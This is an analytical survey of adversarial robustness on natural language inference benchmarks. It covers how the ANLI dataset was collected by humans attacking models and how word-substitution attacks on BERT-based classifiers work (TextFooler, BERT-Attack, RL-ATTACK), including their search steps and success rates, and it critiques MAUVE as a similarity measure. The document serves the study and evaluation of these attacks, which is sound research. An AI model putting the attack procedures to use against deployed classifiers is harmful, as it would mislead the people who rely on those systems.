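# Robustness gains on natural language inference benchmarks: real generalisation or similarity between attacks and training data

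## What NLI benchmarks measure and what counts as robustness

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it cannot be true, and neutral if it may or may not be true. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their annotators an example of each label for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, since the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

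Researchers score a model by accuracy, the share of premise-hypothesis pairs on which its label matches the one people agreed on. With three equally common labels, random guessing gets about 33% right, and this chance level is important for interpreting adversarial results.

Two large collections supply most of the ordinary training data. Bowman and colleagues' Stanford corpus (SNLI) has about 570,000 pairs, nearly all with photo captions as premises. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres of written and spoken English, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. In both projects, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label, with no model involved.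 By 2019 the best models scored around 91% on MNLI, slightly above the 89% rate at which a single annotator's label matches the majority label. These scores are weaker evidence of understanding than they appear, because hypotheses written this way carry surface cues, such as negation words in contradictions, that can reveal the label without any inference.

### Collecting ANLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, responded by using a model as an opponent during data collection. They collected their dataset, ANLI, in three rounds, R1 to R3 (A1 to A3 in some papers). Each round ran as follows.

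1. A crowdworker receives a context, which is ANLI's word for the premise and usually a passage of several sentences, together with a target label. The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the label but that should lead the current model to choose a different one.
2. The worker sees the model's probabilities for the three labels straight away. If the model got the label right, the worker tries again, up to five times in R1 and up to ten times in the later rounds. If the model got it wrong, the worker notes why it probably erred.
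3. Two other people check each hypothesis that fooled the model. If both agree with the writer's label, the example stands. If they split, a third person breaks the tie, and an example on which nobody can agree drops out.
4. The researchers set aside development and test sets, put the remaining examples into a training set, train a new model on everything collected so far plus the older NLI data, and begin the next round against that model.

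The opponent in R1 was BERT-Large, a pretrained language model from 2018. In R2 and R3 it was RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same general design. The researchers trained an ensemble of RoBERTa copies with different random seeds and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

| Round | Model attacked | Data it had learned from | Source of the contexts | Train / development / test |
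|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | BERT-Large | SNLI, MNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| R2 | RoBERTa ensemble | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER (a fact-checking dataset recast as NLI), R1 | Wikipedia, new passages | 45,460 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| R3 | RoBERTa ensemble | the same plus R2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to articles, texts from an older entailment challenge | 100,459 / 1,200 / 1,200 |

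In each ANLI round, the development and test sets contain only verified model errors, while the training set also includes unverified hypotheses that the model labelled correctly. Fewer than one in five R1 examples was a verified error, and fewer than one in ten in R2 and R3, so most of ANLI's adversarial training data consists of failed attacks.

### Why the attacked model starts below chance

BERT-Large scores 0% on the R1 test set because an example could enter the set only if that model had mislabelled it. The score therefore does not measure how bad BERT-Large is at inference, and the same model gets about 87% on MNLI. Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that one could build such a test for any model that makes errors.

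The score of zero applies only to one particular trained copy. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, trained their own BERT-Large, and it misclassified 78% of the R1 items whose labels they had confirmed. A new copy of the same design makes most of the same mistakes, but not all of them. Similarly, an R2 or R3 item had to fool only the copy in use at the time, so the ensemble's score need not be zero. It is still far below chance, at 19.3% on R2 and 20.4% on R3, and Nie and colleagues infer that the writers had found weaknesses of RoBERTa in general.

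A test set selected in this way rewards a new model for disagreeing with the old one. Take R1, where BERT-Large's answer is always wrong, and let $a$ be the share of items on which a new model repeats BERT-Large's answer. Suppose that on the remaining items it has no idea which of the other two labels is right and picks one at random. Its accuracy is then

$$\frac{1-a}{2}.$$

Random guessing repeats the wrong answer a third of the time, and the formula gives 33%. A system that looks up BERT-Large's answer and always avoids it has $a = 0$ and scores 50% without knowing any English. The same system would score about 7% on MNLI. BERT-Large scores 44.2% on R1 after training on the R1 data. Its MNLI accuracy hardly changed, so it clearly did not learn to simply avoid its earlier answers, but the R1 score alone could not rule that out.

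Bowman and Dahl say this creates an incentive to build models that are "different without being better". The test omits the new model's own errors because nobody looked for them. It also omits inferences that the old model already handled, so a new model could lose the ability to make some of them without lowering its ANLI score.

The floor also makes small gains misleading. BERT-Large trained only on SNLI and MNLI scores 28.8% on R3, which is below chance even though R3 targeted RoBERTa, presumably because the two models share many mistakes. If a new training method raised that score to 33%, a results table would show an improvement of four points, but the model would do no better than guessing. With 1,200 test items, sampling error alone spreads a guesser's score over roughly 31% to 36%. An improvement that ends in that range may mean only that the model has stopped making systematic errors,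 without having learned to infer anything.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran this comparison across a wide range of models trained only on SNLI and MNLI. On R2 and R3, most models scored at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models, a later and stronger family, scored above it. RoBERTa-Large, the model type under attack, scored markedly below chance. On R1, about half the models scored at chance and the stronger ones scored clearly above it. ANLI is therefore hard for nearly all models of that generation, and harder still for the model it targeted. Phang and colleagues advise against using the attacked model to judge an adversarial dataset's difficulty. The same caution applies to using it as the baseline for an improvement.

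Bad labels explain little of this. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had an expert annotate all 3,200 development examples, and she disagreed with the recorded label in only 2% to 3% of them. The annotations also give some idea of how the model being attacked shapes each round. Reasoning about numbers mattered in 41% of R1 examples, 39% of R2 and 20% of R3. The share probably fell both because a model trained on number-heavy attacks improves at numbers, so writers try something else, and because Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, while R3 drew on many other kinds of text.

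### Three meanings of robustness

Adversarial training is the obvious remedy for a model that attacks can fool. It involves collecting attack examples, giving them the intended labels, and training the model further on them. Sinha and colleagues define adversarial robustness as a classifier's ability to label adversarial examples correctly. This definition is reasonable, but it doesn't specify which adversarial examples count, and researchers have at least three different kinds in mind.

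**Accuracy on a fixed adversarial set** is measured by giving every new model the same existing attacks. ANLI scores are an example. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that no pretrained model they tried exceeded 70% on R3. Fixed sets take little effort to use and make models comparable, but the attacks were aimed at some other model. Sinha and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own work. They did not ask people to make new attacks on their retrained classifiers, so they cannot say how the classifiers would fare against an opponent who adapts.

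**Resistance to the attack method used in training.** In a re-attack, researchers run the same method against the retrained model and count how often it still succeeds. Adversarial training usually lowers this success rate, and Sinha and colleagues take it as established that training on a given type of automatic attack improves robustness to that type.

ANLI's collection records show how models fared when people attacked them again after further training. Verified model errors fell from 18.3% of examples in R1 to 8.1% in R2, but the target model also changed from BERT to RoBERTa, so the size of any robustness gain is unclear. R2 and R3 are easier to compare because both used RoBERTa ensembles and the same limit on tries. On Wikipedia contexts, the error rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9% and the average number of tries rose from 6.4 to 7.4. This improvement of about a seventh followed the addition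 of 45,000 training examples. It suggests a real but modest gain in resistance to new human attacks, though the evidence comes from only two rounds.

**Accuracy on held-out attacks** is measured on attacks from a method, or a round of collection, that contributed nothing to training. For a model trained on R1 only, R2 and R3 are held out. They are still fairly similar to R1, because the interface, instructions and general procedure stayed the same, and R2 also kept Wikipedia as its source. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) used a test set less like the training data. They ran 20 rounds of adversarial collection on ten passages, then tested on about 1,000 hypotheses that NLI researchers had written with no model in the loop. Strictly speaking, those hypotheses are challenging examples, not attacks. But they were not selected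 for causing model errors, so they do not produce an artificially low baseline. Wallace and colleagues chose this design because earlier work with one to three rounds had given mixed results on non-adversarial test data.

A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Claims of "improved robustness on ANLI" are usually based on performance on a fixed set of examples, although the word "robustness" suggests performance on held-out attacks. Much of the disagreement comes from conflating the two.

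### Two readings of a gain

Suppose a model trains on adversarial examples and its accuracy on an adversarial test set rises by ten points. One interpretation is that the model has become more robust in general, because it can draw inferences it could not draw before or relies less on cues that attackers can exploit. If so, the gain should extend to attacks made by other people and with other methods, and at least part of it should remain when attackers target the retrained model. A model that sees only the hypothesis, and so cannot draw the inference, should not show a similar gain.

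The rival explanation is that the model scores higher because the test attacks resemble the training attacks. On this account, the model has learned the patterns of this particular collection, including its topics and phrasings, which sentence forms tend to go with which label, and which answer the attacked model usually got wrong. The gain should then be largest where test and training examples are most alike, and shrink as they become less similar. On attacks made differently, accuracy should improve little beyond a return to chance, and attacking the model again should quickly reveal new weaknesses.

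A ten-point gain can come partly from real generalisation and partly from similarity between the attacks and the training data, so the useful question is how many points each accounts for. Sinha and colleagues studied a similar but separate question, whether synthetic training examples protect a model better when they resemble the attacks that people will write in future. Their answer helps in choosing training data, but it would not settle whether similarity between training and test sets inflates a score.

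Nie and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much of a gain depends on familiarity with particular writers. They kept some writers out of the training data and reported accuracy separately on those writers' test examples. BERT-Large trained on SNLI and MNLI scores about the same on this subset as on the whole test set (19.9% against 19.8%), so the unfamiliar writers' examples are no harder in themselves. After training on all three ANLI rounds, it scores 46.3% on the subset and 50.5% on the whole. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible, but that seems too quick, since the gap was absent before ANLI training and widened with each round added. Still, about 26 of the 31 points gained carry over to unfamiliar writers. The true effect of familiarity is somewhat larger than the remaining four or five points, because the whole test set also includes the unfamiliar writers.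 The comparison captures only the effect of personal writing habits, because all the writers used the same interface and instructions and wrote against the same models.

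## How small word edits turn a benchmark hypothesis into an attack

Human attacks like those in ANLI are slow and expensive to collect. A program can produce adversarial examples more cheaply by changing a few words in an existing hypothesis until a model gets it wrong, and keeping the original label. Sinha and colleagues generated 50 such edits per R1 hypothesis. Doing this for the whole R1 training set would produce about 850,000 examples, roughly five times as many as people wrote for all three rounds of ANLI training data.

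### TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a widely used attack of this kind. TextFooler treats the model as a black box. It can submit texts and receive a confidence score for each label, but it has no access to the model's parameters or training data. On NLI it normally edits only the hypothesis. The search starts from a pair that the model labels correctly and proceeds as follows.

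1. Rank the words by their effect on the prediction. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label drops. If $F_Y(X)$ is the confidence in the correct label $Y$ for the hypothesis $X$, and $X_{\setminus i}$ is the hypothesis without its $i$-th word, the importance of that word is
$$I_i = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus i}).$$
If the deletion alone flips the prediction, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence in the new label. It then removes stop words, such as "the", "when" and "none", from the ranking.
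2. List possible replacements for the most important word. These are its 50 nearest neighbours in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that related words lie close together. A neighbour needs a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the original word (identical directions score 1). This particular embedding comes from a method designed to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
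3. Discard every candidate whose part of speech differs from that of the original word.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the hypothesis and compare the result with the unedited text, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. Discard the candidate if the similarity falls below a threshold $\epsilon$.
5. If any remaining candidate changes the model's label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers confidence in the correct label the most, and go back to step 2 with the next word. The attack fails if the words run out first.

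The paper describes $\epsilon$ as preset but doesn't give its value. There is also some doubt about the word threshold, because *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) puts it at 0.5 for TextFooler, which would admit much looser synonyms than 0.7. The pseudocode for step 4 differs from the prose by comparing each candidate with the partly edited hypothesis instead of the original. If the program works that way, small changes of meaning can add up without any of them failing the check.

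Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 SNLI test pairs, and the accuracy of a BERT classifier fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. The attack changed 18.5% of the words on average, which is one or two words in a typical eight-word hypothesis, and queried the classifier about 60 times per example. On MNLI, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 9.6%.

The sentence-similarity filter has very little effect on NLI. When Jin and colleagues switched it off, accuracy under attack on SNLI fell only from 4.0% to 3.6%, and the average similarity between original and edited texts only from 0.45 to 0.44. On movie reviews, the same change lowered similarity from 0.65 to 0.58. They attribute the difference to the encoder being less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences as short as SNLI's. Preserving the meaning of a hypothesis therefore depends mostly on the word embedding and the part-of-speech check, neither of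 which takes the premise into account.

### How BERT-Attack differs

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also ranks words by importance and replaces them one by one, but it takes the replacements from BERT's predictions. It measures a word's importance by putting a blank token in its place (masking). It then gives the unmasked sentence to an ordinary copy of BERT, which predicts the most likely words at each position, and tries the top predictions as substitutes.

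BERT's predictions depend on the surrounding sentence, whereas TextFooler uses the same list of neighbours for "director" in every sentence. Li and colleagues leave the original word visible to BERT so that its predictions stay close to that word in meaning. If the attack masked "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT would be as likely to predict "dog" as "cat".

BERT-Attack has no part-of-speech filter and no sentence-similarity check at each step, because Li and colleagues expect a language model's suggestions to fit anyway. They acknowledge that BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms and filter out antonyms with a dictionary, but only for sentiment classification. On NLI, the attack can therefore substitute an antonym, which can easily turn an entailment into a contradiction.

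BERT's accuracy under this attack was 7.4% on SNLI and 7.9% on MNLI. The attack changed fewer words than TextFooler (12.4% versus 18.5% on SNLI) and needed only 16 to 19 queries.

### Are the edits random?

Neither TextFooler nor BERT-Attack learns from the way people attack models, so Sinha and colleagues have a reasonable point when they class both among methods that "rely on random perturbations" and describe TextFooler's edits of ANLI as "small random modifications". But the search itself is not random. When Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's importance ranking with a random choice of words and changed the same share of them, BERT's accuracy on SNLI was 59.2%, compared with 4.0% for the full attack. Li and colleagues found a smaller effect for BERT-Attack on MNLI, where accuracy was 7.9% with the most important words first, 20.2% in random order and 27.2% with the least important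 first.

The edits are also specific to the model that guided the search. Jin and colleagues collected SNLI attacks that had fooled BERT and gave them to ESIM, an older NLI model, which still got 54.6% of them right. When they ran TextFooler against ESIM directly, ESIM's accuracy was 5.1%. If the edits were just random damage to the text, their effect should not depend so much on which model they were made for. Static attack sets can therefore be misleading, since ESIM would look fairly robust if tested only on attacks made for BERT.

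The wording looks arbitrary because the search selects for closeness to the original word in the embedding and for lowering the model's confidence, but not for natural English. An odd near-synonym probably meets these two criteria better than a common one.

The edits in Sinha and colleagues' experiments may have been closer to random, though the paper doesn't settle the matter. Their implementation note describes 50 word-embedding swaps per example, made with the augmentation tools in the TextAttack software library, and it names no target model. A standard TextFooler search would also have no correct prediction to flip for the R1 hypotheses that already fool BERT-Large. But the edited examples whose labels were still correct fooled the original classifier 96% of the time, compared with 78% for unedited R1 items, which is a bit more than one would expect from random swaps.

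### Two edits from ANLI

Sinha and colleagues print six of their TextFooler edits of R1 hypotheses and judge that the label is still correct in three of them.

One of the three has a premise about Sir John Peebles Arbuthnott, a Scottish microbiologist who became principal of a university and later president of the Royal Society of Edinburgh. The original hypothesis is "Sir John Peebles started out as a teacher." Its label is neutral, because the premise doesn't mention his first job. The edit changes two of the eight words, giving "Monsieur John Peebles commenced out as a teacher." "Commenced out" isn't English and "Monsieur" is the wrong title for a Scottish knight, but a reader can still tell what the sentence claims, and the label is still neutral because the premise leaves that claim open. All three classifiers that Sinha and colleagues tried wrongly predicted entailment. It is unclear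 whether the edit caused these errors, because the paper does not list the classifiers' predictions for the original sentence.

In the other example, the premise describes "Aama", the first Nepali film, which King Mahendra invited Hira Singh Khatri to direct. The hypothesis is "Hira Singh Khatri was the director for the movie 'Aama'", an entailment. After editing, it becomes "Hira Seng Khatri was the headmaster for the film 'Aama'". The change from "movie" to "film" is harmless. "Headmaster" is a plausible synonym for the director of a school, and it is a noun like the word it replaces, so it can pass the part-of-speech filter. But films don't have headmasters, and the premise doesn't support calling Khatri one, so entailment is now the wrong label.

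The label would have been wrong even if "director" had stayed. Under Sinha and colleagues' rating rules, a misspelt name refers to a different person, and nobody called Seng appears in the premise. ANLI hypotheses contain many names, so this problem is common. In another of the six, the music project Big Data becomes "Massive Data", so a true statement about its albums becomes a statement about an entity that isn't in the premise.

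BERT-Attack has fewer filters, so its errors can be worse. One R1 premise describes the Walloon Legion as a volunteer unit recruited in Wallonia and Brussels. BERT-Attack changed the hypothesis "The Walloon Legion was partly recruited from Brussels" into "The Walloon Legion was not a volunteers units". The new sentence contradicts the premise, but the recorded label was still entailment. A part-of-speech check would presumably have stopped the attack from replacing "recruited" with "a".

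### What an edit leaves in place

Even a bad edit leaves most of the example unchanged. The premise is identical. The hypothesis has the same number of words, because each substitution swaps one word for another, and under TextFooler it has nearly the same syntax, because nouns replace nouns and verbs replace verbs. Six of the eight words are unchanged in the Peebles example and seven of the ten in the "Aama" example. The stop-word filter also prevents changes to words such as "none", which are among the surface cues that can reveal a label in NLI data.

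This affects what a robustness gain means in two ways. Edited hypotheses tend to resemble the originals regardless of how the edits affect meaning, and a similarity score between the two sets will largely reflect that resemblance. Training on 50 edits of each hypothesis also repeatedly shows the model the same premises and sentence patterns with the same labels. It adds unusual vocabulary but very little of the new reasoning that a human attacker might think of.

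The program also copies the recorded label, which remains correct only if the edit preserved the relation between hypothesis and premise. A small edit can change the correct label more easily in NLI than in most tasks. Jin and colleagues give the example of the premise "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis "a kid is running". Changing "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis changes the correct label from entailment to neutral, although the two words are close in meaning. The same swap in a film review would not change how positive or negative the review is.

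### Why label validity decides what a score means

Suppose that a share $v$ of the edited examples still deserve their recorded label. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy on those examples, and let $q$ be the share of the remaining examples on which it gives the outdated label. Its measured accuracy is then

$$vp + (1-v)q.$$

A perfect reader has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, and so scores $v$. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 TextFooler edits of R1 by hand and found that only 51% had correct labels, so a perfect reader would score about 51% on that set. A model that had labelled all the originals correctly and ignored the edits would score 100%. It would count as more robust than the perfect reader by this measure, even though it misses changes in meaning such as the one from "director" to "headmaster".

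The search makes wrong labels more common among successful attacks, because it keeps an edit only if the model's answer changes, and an accurate model should change its answer when the meaning changes. A better model makes fewer real mistakes, so in a larger share of the "successful" attacks against it, the model was right and the label was wrong. Label error rates measured on attacks against BERT may therefore be too low for attacks against stronger models.

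Wrong labels do not explain most of the accuracy drop in the original results, though. Two judges labelled 100 of the SNLI attacks on BERT alongside the originals, and Jin and colleagues report that the labels of original and edited sentences agreed 85% of the time. Even if BERT had been right on all of the other 15%, its true accuracy under attack would have been about 19% rather than 4%, still far below the 89% it scored before the attack.

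The labels also affect what a model learns from adversarial training. Jin and colleagues added TextFooler examples to the SNLI training data and attacked the retrained BERT again, and its accuracy under attack rose from 4.0% to 8.3%. Li and colleagues used BERT-Attack on MNLI, where accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1% and accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed. Both models became more resistant to the attack used in their training. But some of the training examples kept their old label after their meaning had changed, so the model learned to keep its old answer in such cases. If the second attack copied labels in the same way, those wrong answers would count as robustness.

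### Human checks in 2020 and 2021

The early papers on these attacks included human checks, with mixed results. Li and colleagues had three annotators label 100 original MNLI examples and 100 edited by BERT-Attack. The majority label matched the benchmark label for 90% of the originals and 70% of the edited examples. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the many words that the premise and hypothesis share, which make a pair harder to judge after one side changes. It is at least as likely that the edits had made some of the benchmark labels wrong.

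Morris and colleagues argued that such studies had often asked the wrong question, because people may well call two sentences "similar" when they differ by one word, even if that word reverses the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead asked judges whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of an older method, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. In a description of a film, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". For half of TextFooler's edits, an automatic grammar checker also found more errors in the edited text than in the original.

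Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler, with the same search but higher similarity thresholds and a grammar check. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so most of the original attack's successes came from edits that its own stated standards should have excluded. Training models on the original TextFooler's examples lowered their accuracy, but training on the stricter version's examples did not. The meaning ratings come from film and business reviews, so they don't carry over directly to NLI, where they probably understate the problem. In Jin and colleagues' own check, labels agreed 92% of the time on film reviews and 85% on SNLI.

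*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the largest of these checks, came a year later. It introduced AdvGLUE, a benchmark built by applying 14 attack methods to five language tasks, including MNLI. Each automatic word-level attack targeted BERT, RoBERTa or a RoBERTa ensemble, and an example was kept only if it also fooled the other two. Word-level edits could change no more than 15% of the words. Five annotators then labelled the remaining examples, and at least four had to agree on the original label.

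Only about 10% of the attack examples met that last condition. Some of the other 90% were just confusing, not wrongly labelled. Four out of five is a demanding standard, but ordinary examples would mostly meet it. Single MNLI annotators agree with the majority label 89% of the time, so if they err independently, at least four of five will match it on roughly 90% of items. The strictness of the rule therefore can't explain a rate as low as 10%. The 10% figure pools all the tasks and methods, so it doesn't give a rate for TextFooler on NLI. Requiring each example to fool three models may also have lowered it, because one reliable way to change three models' answers is to change the meaning.

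The models still did badly on the remaining examples. ELECTRA, one of the strongest at the time, averaged 93.2 on the ordinary tasks and 41.7 on AdvGLUE. Since people had checked these labels, the drop is better evidence of real weakness than a raw attack success rate. It is weaker evidence about small word edits in particular, because only 69 of the 1,864 MNLI items came from TextFooler and 114 from BERT-Attack. Another 402 use typos, and 386 use distractions such as "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis. A further 193 come from ANLI, so AdvGLUE is not entirely a held-out test for a model trained on ANLI.

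### RL-ATTACK

TextFooler and BERT-Attack propose the same replacements for every target model and use the target's outputs only to choose among them. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model that proposes the replacements. This attacker is a BERT language model in which only about 0.6 million of the 109.5 million parameters are trained. During training, it swaps tokens (words, word pieces or punctuation marks) at random positions in the premise and hypothesis. The reward is the resulting drop in the target model's confidence in the correct label, and training makes high-reward swaps more likely.

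The attack then follows the usual pattern. It ranks tokens by their effect on the model's prediction and tries up to 40 replacements for each of the top three. It keeps the replacements that lower the model's confidence the most, until the predicted label changes. At evaluation, it edits only the hypothesis, so the results are comparable with earlier work.

| | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | RL-ATTACK |
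|---|---|---|---|
| Source of replacements | 50 nearest neighbours in a synonym embedding | BERT's likeliest words in context | BERT trained against the target model |
| Checks during the search | part of speech, sentence similarity | stop words | none described |
| BERT's accuracy under attack, SNLI | 4.0% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| BERT's accuracy under attack, MNLI | 9.6% | 7.9% | 0.9% |
| Queries per example, SNLI / MNLI | 60 / 78 | 16 / 19 | 13 / 15 |

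The MNLI row uses the "matched" test examples, which come from the same genres as the training data. On the "mismatched" examples, which come from other genres, RL-ATTACK reduces BERT's accuracy to 0.8%. Much of the attack's strength comes from the search rather than the training. When an untrained BERT supplies the replacements, accuracy still falls to 5.7% on SNLI and 3.0% on MNLI.

Chen and colleagues also report that RL-ATTACK alters only 5.1% of the text on SNLI, compared with 18.5% for TextFooler. These figures can't have the same basis. Changing one word in an eight-word hypothesis alters 12.5% of it, so the 5.1% is presumably a share of the premise and hypothesis together.

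More seriously, nobody checked whether the labels still held after the edits. The reward can include a term for preserving meaning, but Chen and colleagues set its weight to zero in the NLI experiments, and they acknowledge that the attack has no explicit constraint on grammar. Some of the edits are clearly harmless. In their example, the hypothesis "Bin Ladin's agenda stood out among those people." loses its full stop and gains a letter, so that it ends in "peopleg", and BERT switches from entailment to neutral. A person would see a typo, so this is an error by the model. But the attacker can use any of the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary, including "not", and it earns the same reward for an edit that makes the old label false. Without human labels for a sample of the edited pairs, we can't tell how much of the 0.9% result on MNLI reflects BERT's mistakes and how much reflects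 correct answers to a changed question.

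## How similarity between two sets of examples is measured

Anyone who claims that a model scores well because the test attacks resemble its training data needs a way to measure that resemblance, called distributional similarity. It is how alike two sets of examples are overall in wording, topic and form. Two sets of photo captions can be very similar without sharing a sentence.

### How MAUVE works

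Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) proposed MAUVE, a score for how close machine-written text comes to human writing. It can compare any two sets of texts, here a set $P$ of test attacks and a set $Q$ of training attacks.

1. Run every text through a language model (GPT-2 Large by default) to get an embedding, a vector that represents the whole text.
2. Pool the vectors from both sets and group nearby ones with k-means, a standard clustering method. Each cluster is a bin, and the default is 500 bins.
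3. Work out what share of each set falls into each bin. For the $N$ texts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ in $P$, the share in bin $j$ is
$$P(j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\phi(x_i) = j],$$
where $\phi(x)$ is the bin of text $x$. The histogram for $Q$ works the same way.
4. Mix the two histograms in some proportion $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so that $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$. Measure how far each histogram is from the mixture with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two match:
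$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,|\, R_\lambda) = \sum_j P(j) \log \frac{P(j)}{R_\lambda(j)}.$$
5. Turn the two divergences into a point with coordinates
$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q | R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P | R_\lambda)}\right),$$
where $c$ is a scaling constant, normally 5. As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, the point traces a curve. MAUVE is the area under that curve, with its ends joined to (1, 0) and (0, 1).

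The comparison uses mixtures because the KL divergence between $P$ and $Q$ becomes infinite if one set has texts in a bin where the other has none. A mixture has texts in every bin that either set uses, so the divergences stay finite.

For a small example, suppose there are only two bins, one for hypotheses about dates and numbers and one for everything else. The test attacks split 75% to 25% between them, and the training attacks split 25% to 75%. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the mixture is 50/50, and

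$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,|\, R_{0.5}) = 0.75 \ln 1.5 + 0.25 \ln 0.5 \approx 0.131.$$

The other divergence is the same by symmetry. Since $e^{-5 \times 0.131} \approx 0.52$, the curve passes through (0.52, 0.52). As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the mixture approaches $P$, so the divergence of $P$ falls to zero, that of $Q$ rises to 0.549, and the curve ends at (0.06, 1). Its other end is at (1, 0.06). The area under the curve is about 0.56. It would be exactly 1 for identical histograms and about 0.004 for two sets with no bin in common.

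MAUVE gives sensible scores on the long texts that Pillutla and colleagues designed it for. GPT-2 text generated with a good sampling method scored 0.94 against human text, while text generated with a method known for repetitive output scored 0.02. MAUVE's ranking of eight combinations of model size and sampling method had a correlation of 0.95 with people's judgments of how human the text seemed.

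MAUVE is symmetric, which is a drawback for comparing training and test data. Suppose all the test attacks fall into one bin, and the training attacks are split evenly between that bin and another. Every test attack then closely resembles half of the training attacks, and MAUVE is about 0.28. If the two sets are swapped, half of the test attacks resemble nothing in training, which makes the test a much better check of generalisation, but MAUVE is still about 0.28.

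### Why single scores mean little

In the two-bin example, changing $c$ from 5 to 1 raises the score from 0.56 to 0.96 with the same texts. The score also depends on the number of bins. Merging bins can only hide differences between the sets, and with a single bin every pair of sets would score 1. Pillutla and colleagues found that the ranking of text generators hardly changed between 100 and 5,000 bins (correlations of at least 0.99), though the scores themselves can shift.

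More bins also require more texts. In a follow-up, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, bounded the error of a closely related score. With $k$ bins and $n$ texts per set, the expected error is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} + \frac{k}{n} + \frac{1}{k},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The last term is the detail lost by lumping texts together, and the first two are sampling error. They recommend at least 1,000 texts per set and warn that smaller samples usually score too high. That is a little surprising, because with a fixed number of bins, chance differences between small samples should push the score down. The likely reason is that people use fewer bins for smaller samples. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to synthetic data, advises using the same sample size in every comparison. *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain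 and Out-of-Domain Samples* (2023) goes further and cuts all of its NLI datasets to the size of the smallest.

ANLI's test sets are just about large enough to meet the recommended minimum, but the length of their texts is a bigger problem. The follow-up recommends texts of at least 256 tokens, roughly 190 words, and warns that MAUVE may miss differences between shorter ones. ANLI hypotheses average about 10 words and the premises 54, according to *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A high MAUVE score between two sets of NLI hypotheses may therefore only mean that the texts are too short for MAUVE to distinguish the sets.

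The choice of embedding model can also change the score. *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a paper on private text generation, computed MAUVE for one synthetic dataset with several embedding models and found that the weaker ones inflated the score. GPT-2 and RoBERTa embeddings, however, rank text generators in almost the same order. Some of the models in *ACTG-ARL* read only the beginning of a text, and one stops after 75 tokens. If an ANLI premise is placed first, that limit would often cut off part or all of the hypothesis, which the attacker wrote.

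For these reasons, Pillutla and colleagues say that absolute scores are not very meaningful and recommend MAUVE for relative comparisons. They also recommend reporting the spread over several runs, because k-means starts from random positions. We can learn very little from a MAUVE of 0.9 between R1 and R2 on its own. We can reasonably claim that R1 is closer to R2 than to R3 if both comparisons use the same embedding, number of bins and sample size, and the gap is larger than the spread between runs.

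### Why an edited set lands near its source

TextFooler edits so little of a hypothesis that the embedding usually moves only a short distance, so most edited hypotheses should stay in the same bin as the original or move to a neighbouring one. If the comparison includes the premise, the edit is an even smaller share of the text, at one or two words in about 64.

MAUVE also doesn't reflect most of the movement between bins that does occur. It compares only the totals in each bin, so if one edit moves a hypothesis from bin A to bin B and another edit moves a different hypothesis from B to A, the two cancel out. Small net shifts barely lower the score. If the originals split 75/25 between two bins and the edited versions split 70/30, MAUVE is about 0.9998.

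An edited set could score closer to its source than a fresh batch of hypotheses by the same writers would, because it shares the source's chance variation in how many texts fall into each bin. Counting every edited text also overstates the sample size. With 50 edits per hypothesis, 1,000 edited texts may come from as few as 20 originals, far fewer independent texts than the recommended minimum.

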